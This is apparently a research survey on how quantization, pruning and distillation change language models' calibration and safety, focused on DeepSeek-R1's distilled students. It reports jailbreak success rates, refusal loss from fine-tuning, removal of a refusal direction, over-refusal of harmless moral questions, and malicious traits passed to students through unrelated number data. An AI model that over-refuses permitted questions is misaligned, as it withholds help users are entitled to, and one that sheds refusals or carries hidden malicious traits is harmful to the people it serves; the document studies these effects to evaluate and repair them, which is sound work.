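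The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time for any model, however bad, as long as the new questions resemble the ones set aside. But this rate is an average, and *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that it may not hold for every subgroup. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the rate on the remaining hard questions can be as low as 70%.

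### Twelve compressed models

The benchmark *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (June 2026) applies this method to quantized and pruned copies of 12 models, which come from four families and have 1 to 70 billion weights. It follows the protocol of *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and covers question answering, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, dialogue and summarization. Every question has six options, two of which are always "I don't know" and "None of the above". Each task has 2,000 questions, half of which are used to set the cutoff and the rest to test it.

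Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the average set size, over the five tasks.

| Model | Original | AWQ, 4-bit weights | QuaRot, 4-bit weights and inputs | Wanda, half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1, 3.09 | 43.2, 3.19 | 22.0, 5.65 | 31.1, 3.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.7, 2.60 | 59.7, 2.80 | 45.9, 3.32 | 49.1, 2.97 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.5, 2.17 | 73.2, 2.18 | 66.5, 2.54 | 66.6, 2.42 |
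| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3, 2.45 | 67.6, 2.53 | 45.8, 3.20 | 43.7, 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6, 1.92 | 75.1, 2.14 | not tested | 64.9, 2.29 |

The benchmark's main conclusion is that compression can affect accuracy and uncertainty differently. With AWQ, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on commonsense inference rose from 59.6% to 61.2%, yet its prediction sets grew from 2.83 options to 3.13. Pruning with Wanda cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on question answering from 62.9% to 46.0%, while its prediction sets grew only from 2.98 options to 3.09.

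That second case is due in large part to how the benchmark measures uncertainty. It averages the set sizes from two versions of conformal prediction, which moved in opposite directions here. Sets from the simple cutoff grew from 2.54 to 2.89 options, while sets from the running total shrank from 3.42 to 3.29. Set size also can't grow much in a weak model. A model that can only rule out the two filler options and guess among the other four needs just 3.6 options on average to include the right one 90% of the time.

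Heavy quantization affected larger models less. Under QuaRot, the sets grew by 2.56 options in Llama-2-7B, 0.72 in the 13B model and 0.37 in the 70B model. Size gave less protection against pruning. When magnitude pruning removed half of Llama-3.1-70B's weights, its sets on commonsense inference grew from 1.89 to 3.25 options.

The third finding is that uncertainty often jumps at some level of compression instead of rising steadily. As Wanda pruned more of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the average prediction set for reading comprehension grew from 1.89 options to 2.06 at 40% pruned, then to 2.53 at 50%. But accuracy fell from 81.0% to 59.4% between 40% and 50%, so a standard accuracy test would also have shown the damage.

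Some of the benchmark's results look faulty. The uncompressed Qwen3-32B reached only 65% coverage on question answering, which the method should make almost impossible. Removing a fifth of Qwen3-30B-A3B with LLM-Pruner supposedly raised its accuracy from 47% to 74%. Nothing in the Llama results is as odd, and they favour the kind of copy most people download. Across the nine models in the main results table, no copy with 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs needed more than 0.24 extra options on average.

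Larger answer sets also don't indicate miscalibration, because the benchmark calculates a new cutoff for each compressed model, and a less accurate model should then produce larger sets. An operator who switches to the compressed model but keeps the original's cutoff doesn't get this adjustment, so the sets may omit the right answer more often than the stated error rate.

### Distilled students and reasoning models

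Distillation can make a student overconfident even when its teacher is not. Suppose a teacher gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%. A student trained only on the more likely answer learns to give it nearly 100%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students trained on the teacher's top choice were overconfident relative to the teacher, except with the largest teachers. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that students trained on a single response per prompt also learn probability distributions that are too narrow. Averaging several teacher responses reduces the problem but requires generating those extra responses.

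Matching the teacher's full probabilities avoids this but copies the teacher's mistakes. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on algebra word problems but an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained to match those probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A second student learned from a small classifier that took the teacher's internal activity as input, and its confidence of 35.5% was much closer to its accuracy of 29.4%.

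Students can keep useful uncertainty estimates if they are trained to. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes students whose accuracy and uncertainty estimates were comparable to their teachers', though only on text classification. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as largely untested for agents, which take many steps. A student's small errors add up over those steps and lead it into situations the teacher never encountered.

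Evidence on quantized reasoning models is thinner still, and the nearest results come from uncompressed models that also process images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that written-out reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities. For InternVL3-9B on a visual mathematics test, calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between several sampled answers in all 16 comparisons. If quantized reasoning models behave the same way, token probabilities, which need only one run, are an unreliable measure of confidence, and the better measure requires several runs per question.

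### Routing questions by confidence

Many cost-saving systems let a cheap model answer when its confidence is high and send the remaining questions to an expensive model or a person. Suppose the cheap model answers 600 of 1,000 questions with an average confidence of 85%, and 85% of those answers are right, so it gets 90 wrong. If a compressed copy is just as confident but right only 75% of the time, it still answers the same 600 questions but gets 150 wrong. The bill for the expensive model does not change, so the operator has no obvious reason to check the compressed model's accuracy.

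A copy that loses confidence causes a more visible problem than one that stays confident while losing accuracy, because the router sends more questions to the expensive model and the bill rises. The 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B has the more dangerous problem, since its average confidence stayed at 68% while its accuracy fell by 14 points. An automatic router can miss wrong answers from such a model, and so can a person who double-checks only the answers it marks as doubtful.

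### What recalibration can repair

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as dividing the model's raw scores z by a single number T, fitted on questions with known answers:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options at 90% and 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. This corrects the model that gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and got 75 right.

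Cacioli cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which such after-the-fact corrections succeeded on quantized models. They work best when the copy is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, because a single temperature is too coarse to correct distortion that varies. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in models trained with human feedback by predicting a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods. Compressed models may need the same treatment, because the effect of compression on confidence differs so much between tasks.

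Changing the temperature cannot restore information that the model has lost. The highest-scoring option stays the highest, so every flipped answer stays flipped. In the example, the 25 wrong answers and the 75 right ones now all have 75% confidence. Refitting a temperature for the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B could bring its average confidence down to its accuracy but would do little to improve its AUROC of 0.56.

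Refitting a conformal cutoff has a similar limit. It restores 90% coverage, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a weak student's prediction sets are then valid but too large to be informative. For Llama-2-7B under QuaRot, the sets had to include an average of 5.65 of the six options.

Running the model more than once adds information. Khan and colleagues gave the model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the probabilities. For the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the calibration error from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised the AUROC to 0.66. But four passes at 4 bits read slightly more data from memory than one pass at 16 bits, which cancels the saving from quantization. Two passes at 6 bits read about a quarter less data than four at 4 bits and were more accurate.

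All of these repairs except repeated sampling require the model's probabilities, which proprietary services often hide. Customers can ask the model how confident it is, but *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites evidence that most of the scores models give fall between 80 and 100, whether or not the answer is right.

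## The six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six much smaller models distilled from it. R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, but a host must keep all of them in memory, which takes about 671 GB even at 8 bits per weight. The distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight model fits on a single 80 GB chip at 16 bits. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that it beats OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini in mathematics and coding. A buyer comparing price and benchmark scores would find it very attractive.

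### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek used the simpler kind of distillation, supervised fine-tuning on finished text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 804,745 training samples. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. For other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, DeepSeek reused part of the training data of its chat model V3 and added some software engineering samples. The token shares below are calculated from the sample counts and average lengths.

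| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The list has no category for safety, though the reused chat data may well include some refusals. Any refusals must be among the general samples, which make up 22% of all samples but only 6% of the tokens, so these samples have little weight if every token counts equally in training.

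DeepSeek trained R1 itself on the same samples, then put it through a final round of reinforcement learning. This round rewarded harmless replies only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, using a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek did not put the distilled models through this round, so they did not receive R1's explicit safety training.

Even with that round, Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Robust Intelligence (a Cisco subsidiary) and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against R1.

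### Which students had refusals to lose

Whether distillation removed a student's refusals depends on what the student was before. DeepSeek published a list of its starting models, and later studies describe them differently:

| Student | DeepSeek's starting model | Baseline in the China Unicom test | Baseline in the Huawei test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | not tested |
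| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | not tested |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

"Instruct" in a model's name means the developer has already trained it to follow instructions and, normally, to refuse harmful ones. Only the Llama-70B student started from such a model. The other five started from pretrained models, two of them specialised in mathematics. A pretrained model may occasionally refuse because its training data includes output from other chatbots. Guo and colleagues found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages they had collected to train V3.

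Comparing a student with the Instruct model of the same size shows a buyer whether the student is less safe than the ordinary chat model it would replace. For five of the six students, though, a lower score doesn't mean that distillation removed refusals, because those students weren't trained from the Instruct model. Any refusals they have come mainly from DeepSeek's samples.

### A test in Chinese

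Zhang and colleagues, who work for the large telecommunications company China Unicom, tested the six students and the six Instruct models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety test with two parts. One part has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content in five areas: discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights, and the security requirements of particular services. The other has risky questions that a model should decline.

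Accuracy on the multiple-choice part fell for four students and rose for two. The published percentages imply 1,567 questions, 460 of them on discrimination, so that area can be separated from the rest. Each cell gives the Instruct model's accuracy and then the student's, in percent.

| Student | All questions | Discrimination | The other four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5, 54.4 | 50.7, 38.3 | 51.9, 61.2 |
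| Qwen-7B | 70.0, 66.5 | 61.5, 36.1 | 73.5, 79.1 |
| Llama-8B | 69.2, 76.5 | 66.7, 64.8 | 70.2, 81.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6, 81.9 | 83.5, 64.8 | 95.0, 89.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7, 82.1 | 73.5, 57.0 | 93.6, 92.6 |
| Llama-70B | 87.4, 82.6 | 76.5, 62.2 | 92.0, 91.1 |

All six students did worse on discrimination, and the two smallest Qwen students each dropped 44 points on discrimination based on health. Only Qwen-14B clearly did worse on the other questions. Qwen-7B, one of the four students that declined overall, beat its Instruct counterpart by more than 5 points on those questions.

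Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains come from knowledge. The mathematics models had little general training, and Llama-3.1-8B had seen little Chinese, so DeepSeek's samples gave them knowledge they lacked. This is plausible, and it means the test partly measures how well a model reads Chinese. Some of the students' losses may therefore be larger than they appear, because better Chinese would have offset part of them.

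Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model responded to the risky questions by declining, by giving a responsible reply with positive guidance, or by giving a harmful reply. Each cell gives the Instruct model's percentage first and the student's second.

| Student | Declined | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 59.0, 59.0 | 49.2, 47.1 | 15.8, 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 64.1, 60.5 | 62.2, 49.0 | 7.1, 3.0 |
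| Llama-8B | 60.7, 59.4 | 44.7, 50.8 | 3.7, 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 63.9, 59.4 | 63.7, 50.5 | 0.0, 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 63.7, 62.9 | 63.3, 52.7 | 0.0, 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | 52.5, 55.1 | 50.3, 53.8 | 6.9, 3.5 |

The students refused almost as often as the Instruct models. The largest change is 4.5 points, which chance could explain. The percentages imply 463 questions, so the difference between two refusal rates near 60% has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the two sets of replies are independent. The similar refusal rates are a surprisingly good result for five models that started without safety training, and they suggest that DeepSeek's general samples did contain refusals or something close to them.

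The rate of responsible replies fell much more than the refusal rate, by 11 to 13 points in three of the Qwen students. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct declined 63.9% of the questions and replied responsibly to 63.7%, while its student declined 59.4% and replied responsibly to 50.5%. The student declined almost as often but was less likely to direct the user to a better alternative.

Harmful replies became rarer in four of the six students. The Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B students gave six and four harmful replies, respectively, while the Instruct models gave none, but these counts are too small to say much about how often harmful replies would occur in use. Zhang and colleagues' figures show weaker recognition of discrimination and less guidance, but no general rise in harm. These findings are narrower than their conclusion that distillation generally degrades safety.

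Llama-70B, the only student model that refused questions before distillation, refused slightly more often afterward, and its harmful replies fell by half. Zhang and colleagues again attribute this to the Chinese text in the samples. Alternatively, the test may have missed damage to the model's safety training, because it used plain questions in Chinese and Meta did that training mainly in other languages.

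### Huawei's test of five students

The damage to the Llama-70B student appears in a larger study from the technology company Huawei, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026). The study tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion weights each. It used about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets and repeated them with several manipulations meant to push a model towards compliance, making 4.6 million calls in total. Each model ran at its developer's recommended settings. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled every reply nine times, and the study used the majority label.

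Five of the 32 models were distilled from R1. Four belong to the group released in January 2025, and the fifth, from May 2025, is based on Qwen3-8B.

One manipulation succeeded on about 41 of the 520 requests in AdvBench (7.9%) against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and on about 305 (58.6%) against the Llama-70B student.

Some of this increase may have other causes. DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3, so the comparison also includes any difference between two versions of Meta's model. Li and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, which gives a reasoning model one more way to fail than an ordinary chat model. They acknowledge that their classifier sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before declining it. In a comparable test of the May student on another dataset, counting the reasoning raised the unsafe rate from 7.5% to 9.0%,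 and an effect of that size would explain very little of the 51-point rise.

Under the same kind of manipulation, two Qwen students, Qwen-32B and the May student, were more resistant than their baselines. Li and colleagues describe the change in Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B as negligible. They compared the three January Qwen students with pretrained models, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Instruct versions. Because the baselines differ, the Qwen-32B student can look safer than its baseline in Li and colleagues' study and slightly less safe in Zhang and colleagues' study without the results contradicting each other.

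This pattern fits the history of the models. The one January student that started with refusals lost most of them under pressure, and the others had few to lose. However, the pattern rests on only five pairs, and the May student fits it less well, because Qwen3-8B already had instruction training and its student still improved.

Under the strongest manipulation, the distilled models were generally more vulnerable than their starting models, including the pretrained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that learning R1's reasoning makes a model better at understanding and carrying out the request in a prompt. If so, distillation can increase harm even in a model that had no refusal behavior to lose, because it makes a rambling pretrained model more useful to an attacker. A developer would have to offset this side effect of greater competence with extra safety training.

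The paper concludes that simple distillation for reasoning leads to "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". That conclusion is too broad for the results under the milder manipulation, where one of the five student models clearly got worse.

### Six kinds of trustworthiness

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compares instruction-tuned models with reasoning models made by distillation, reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on curated reasoning examples. The distilled models are the R1 students Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B. Kini and colleagues judged only the final answers, which avoids the problem with the Huawei counts.

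Their most dramatic result is the fall in safety on HADES, a collection of adversarial requests that other researchers built for models that process images. The share of attacks that failed dropped from 80% for the Instruct models to 20% for the students. The other averages are much less uniform.

| Measure | Instruct models | R1 students |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
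| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic content | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped replies, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy on moral questions | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

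The distilled models leaked less private data, and their toxicity hardly changed. In their summary, Kini and colleagues report that all six kinds of trustworthiness deteriorate, but this is wrong about privacy for the distilled models. The summary takes its safety figures from the distilled models, its stereotyping figures from the models trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest from the fine-tuned ones.

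Stereotyping at least doubled, which agrees with the Chinese test, where discrimination was the only area in which every distilled model did worse. Two teams found this weakness using different languages and questions, so it is the best-supported decline in these models.

The students declined almost a third of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, while most of the harmful requests in HADES succeeded. They seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just more permissive, although the prompts came from different datasets. The students also declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25% for the Instruct models, which makes them a worse choice for anyone who relies on a model to decline questions it can't know the answer to.

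The 60-point fall in safety doesn't match the finding of Zhang and colleagues, who saw almost no change in refusals for the same four students. The discrepancy is probably partly because HADES prompts are adversarial. The baselines may also differ. For at least one analysis, Kini and colleagues paired the Qwen-1.5B student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general chat model, although DeepSeek had started from the mathematics model.

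The same pairing weakens their explanation that reasoning training makes a model drift from its original behaviour. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' replies. On neutral toxicity prompts, it was 357 for the Qwen-1.5B student and 23 for ordinary instruction tuning. But some of that divergence is the difference between a mathematics model and a chat model, which would exist without distillation. Drift also predicts harm poorly here, since Kini and colleagues found that the distilled models' average toxicity rose by less than 3 points.

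### Repair with 50,000 samples

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the students safer. They wrote about 50,000 samples. Some covered safety topics such as discrimination and infringement, and the rest contained worked reasoning to help the models keep their ability to solve problems. They then fine-tuned all the weights of the six students, and of R1 itself, on this set, which is about 6% as large as the one DeepSeek had used. The table gives averages over the six students.

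| Measure | Instruct models | Students | Repaired students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying risks | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Declined | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The repaired students did better than the Instruct models on all four measures. Zhang and colleagues state that refusals rose by 18.39 points across all seven R1 models, but the averages they report, 60.54% and 68.93%, differ by only 8.39 points.

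The loss in reasoning ability was small. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest drop was 3.1 points, in Llama-8B. On the science test GPQA, changes ranged from −1.8 to +5.0 points. Coding scores fell in every model, by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

It's unclear how far the repair extends. Zhang and colleagues checked it with only one test, which covered the same subjects as the safety samples. They didn't try jailbreaks, where Li and colleagues found the large loss in Llama-70B. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may be excess caution.

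### Distillation or missing safety data

The repair used the same method as the distillation, supervised fine-tuning on written samples, but the samples had different content. It worked at every size from 1.5 billion weights up, so neither the method nor the small size of the students prevents them from behaving safely.

R1's own results in Chinese support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues publish averages with and without R1, so its scores before the repair can be calculated. It replied responsibly to about 67% of the risky questions, compared with 51% for the students. R1 had trained on the same samples as the students, then went through the extra round of training that rewarded harmless replies. It is also a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that round, but the missing safety stage is the most obvious explanation for a gap in responses to risky questions.

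The weakness on discrimination probably has a different cause. The repair raised R1's accuracy in that area by 33.7 points, so R1 can't have scored above 66.3% before it, whereas Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had reached 83.5%. The three largest students scored between 57% and 65%. They seem to have ended up near or below their teacher's level, and here the fault lies in what DeepSeek's samples taught as well as in what they left out. R1 had this weakness despite its final safety round, so adding that round to the students' training might not have been enough.

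Meta had already trained Llama-70B to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it without safety data, on 800,000 samples that gave it little practice in refusing. Kini and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety. If that happened here, 800,000 solutions written by people might have done the same damage, and it would not have depended on R1 being the teacher. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections, and the same risk applied to Llama when they fine-tuned it.

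Another result from Kini and colleagues suggests that the mix of training samples matters. The s1.1 models, which learned from curated reasoning examples, had a toxicity score of 41% even when instructed to avoid toxic content, compared with 14% for the R1 students. They also refused 83% of the harmless moral questions. DeepSeek's general samples may have prevented similar problems in its students, although the two groups differ in other ways.

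On this evidence, most of the shortfall in refusals and guidance comes from leaving out safety data, while distillation itself accounts for the poorer handling of discrimination and perhaps for greater skill at carrying out harmful requests. This division is a judgement, since a fix that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. A direct test would train one copy of the same starting model on DeepSeek's samples, a second on those samples plus safety examples, and a third on solutions that no model had written. None of the three teams did this, though controlled experiments that distil a teacher on harmless data come closer.

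## What a student model inherits from its teacher

The results from the R1 students could not show whether distillation itself reduces refusals, because five of the six rarely refused harmful requests before it. A cleaner test is to take students that already refuse such requests, train them on harmless material, and then send them harmful requests.

### Distillation on harmless instructions

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three pairs of chat models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. A Llama model with 8 billion weights taught one with 3 billion, a Gemma with 9 billion taught one with 2 billion, and a Qwen with 7 billion taught one with 3 billion. The researchers trained the students on 11,435 everyday instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn, each paired with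 a reference answer. Half of each student's training loss measured its error against the reference answer, and half was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's.

The team distilled each student twice, changing only the prompt template, which is the standard text placed around a request. One version used a chat template, which has special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Chat services normally use a template of this kind for every conversation. The other version replaced the tokens with the plain headings "Instruction" and "Response" and kept the rest of the text the same. The team then gave all the students harmful requests in the chat format. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on two collections of these requests.

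| Student | Test | Before | Distilled in plain format | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student more compliant on these tests and on two others. In the plain format, most rates moved by about 3 points or less. The exception is Llama's jump on HarmBench, which may be a fluke because it disappeared when the team tried two other formulas for measuring the student's mismatch with the teacher. The chat-format student still reached about 26% with both formulas.

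The teacher seems to matter less than the extra training. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the students on the reference answers alone, in the chat format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, slightly more than with a teacher. Llama's HarmBench rate rose less, to 22.5%. The same training raised the larger Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%, so the problem isn't confined to very small models. These results make it more plausible that 800,000 solutions written by people would also have weakened R1's Llama-70B student.

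The team thinks the template has this effect because chat models associate refusal with the markers that signal their turn to respond. Training on thousands of examples in which a helpful answer always follows those markers weakens the association, while training on examples without the markers mostly leaves it intact.

If so, training in the plain format should weaken safety in the plain format, and to a large extent it did. When the harmful requests also came without the markers, the plain-format Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0%, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. A company that distils in one format and serves only the other gets some protection, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose the format.

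The plain-format students also learned less. Their average score for matching reference answers rose by 1 to 5 points, while the chat-format students' score rose by 6 to 9. They may have stayed safer in chat because less of the training carried over. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because their plain-format Llama was less useful than a fine-tuned one but more compliant on HarmBench. That argument depends on the doubtful 29.8% figure. Their experiment with mixed formats is better evidence. With half the examples in each format, Gemma got 93% of the gain in usefulness but 65% of the increase on SORRY-Bench, so the two don't rise in proportion.

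In Kadadekar's audit, chat-format distillation rotated the refusal direction much further than quantization had. The direction's cosine similarity with the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.97 or above after plain-format distillation. Part of this drop may come from how the direction was measured, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection as the training data. The direction still contributed to refusals, since removing it from the chat-format Gemma raised compliance on 40 harmful requests from 25% to 62.5%.

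### Refusals copied from a safe teacher

If students lose refusals because their training data contain none, the obvious remedy is to add some. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the China Unicom team) tried a training set made up entirely of a safe model's replies to dangerous prompts in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

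The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any student had before training. The next table shows the students' rates of unsafe replies in percent, and the last column shows their scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only | GSM8K, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4, 62.6, 61.5 |
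| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6, 53.0, 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1, 87.5, 87.7 |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and repeated runs confirmed both results. Llama's increase in unsafe replies was consistent with chance (p ≈ 0.73), although it also gave fewer safe replies and more that made no sense. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, got worse by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

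Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that reinforce one another. One is the content of o1-mini's replies. A language model classified only 57% of them as simple refusals and another 33% as "boundary" replies, careful answers that stay close to a dangerous subject, for instance by discussing controversial history or navigating an unsafe role-play. A student trained on boundary replies learns to engage with dangerous prompts but may not learn the judgement that kept the teacher's answers harmless.

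The team tested this cause by training on the simple refusals alone. Unsafe replies fell below the starting level in Llama and Qwen, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7. The smaller set also meant less training, but mathematics scores dropped about as far as before, which suggests that the safety results improved because of the content of the replies rather than the reduced training.

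There is less evidence for the other two causes. The only evidence that students amplify their teacher's weaknesses is o1-mini's own 3.1%. The third cause is "catastrophic forgetting", in which narrow training erases earlier learning. The students' lower mathematics scores show that they forgot something, but Llama's and Qwen's scores fell about as much when they trained on simple refusals and became safer, so forgetting of this kind doesn't by itself make a model comply.

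Greater fluency may have contributed to the rise in unsafe replies in some languages. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili replies were invalid. After training, fewer were invalid and more were unsafe. However, Llama's unsafe replies fell slightly in Swahili and Javanese. The main results don't include a measure of over-refusal, though a model trained only on refusals could easily start to decline harmless questions.

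### Right answers with worse explanations

*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) found a gap between teacher and student that a test of refusals would miss. The model had to decide whether answering a question about demographic groups correctly requires recognising a difference between them, and explain its decision in a few sentences. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but ethnicity is irrelevant to hiring a software engineer.

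The teacher, DeepSeek's chat model, received the correct decision for each of 4,800 questions and wrote an explanation, with instructions to be brief and not to repeat harmful content. Training on these explanations raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 1,624 test questions from 39.0% to 68.2%. Some of this gain comes from answer format, because before the training Llama's replies often contained no usable decision and were counted as wrong. When they did contain one, it was right about 53% of the time.

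The student's explanations got worse on 26.8% of the test questions, while the teacher's showed the same kinds of harm on 2.0%. In the paper's example, the student correctly decides that a diocese may prefer a Catholic, but justifies this by calling Catholics morally superior. In most of the flagged cases, though, the student failed to point out a harmful assumption that the original model had noticed.

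The teacher had followed an instruction to be careful, but the student received only the finished explanations, where restraint shows mainly in what is left out. Making the restraint more explicit reduced the number of worsened explanations but also lowered accuracy on questions where groups deserve equal treatment. With stronger safety instructions to the teacher, the number of worsened explanations fell from 435 to 182 and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.6%. With explanations of one or two sentences, the figures were 95 and 52.3%.

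Both steps behind the 26.8% figure need care. A toxicity classifier was supposed to flag a case only if the student's score exceeded the original's by 0.01, and an LLM judge then confirmed it. Pan and colleagues report that 119 cases, or 7% of the questions, remained after a repair stage, yet they give the repaired model's 95th-percentile score as about 0.0001. If the rule worked as described, at least 7% of the scores would be above 0.01, so both figures can't be right. The count therefore depends mainly on the judge, which agreed with human labels fairly well (a kappa of 0.66).

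The repair is also less impressive than the 73% reduction suggests, because the team wrote safer explanations for the flagged test questions, trained the student on them, and counted again on the same questions. On four outside tests, the repaired model was less toxic on two but scored higher for hate speech on the other two. The team attributes the higher scores largely to a detector that reacts to any mention of a group.

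### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, students failed to acquire caution even from very cautious teachers. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training data. They instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before.

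Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. The team fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious replies to ordinary questions. They again collected only numbers from it and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious replies to about 10% of neutral questions, while ordinary models almost never did.

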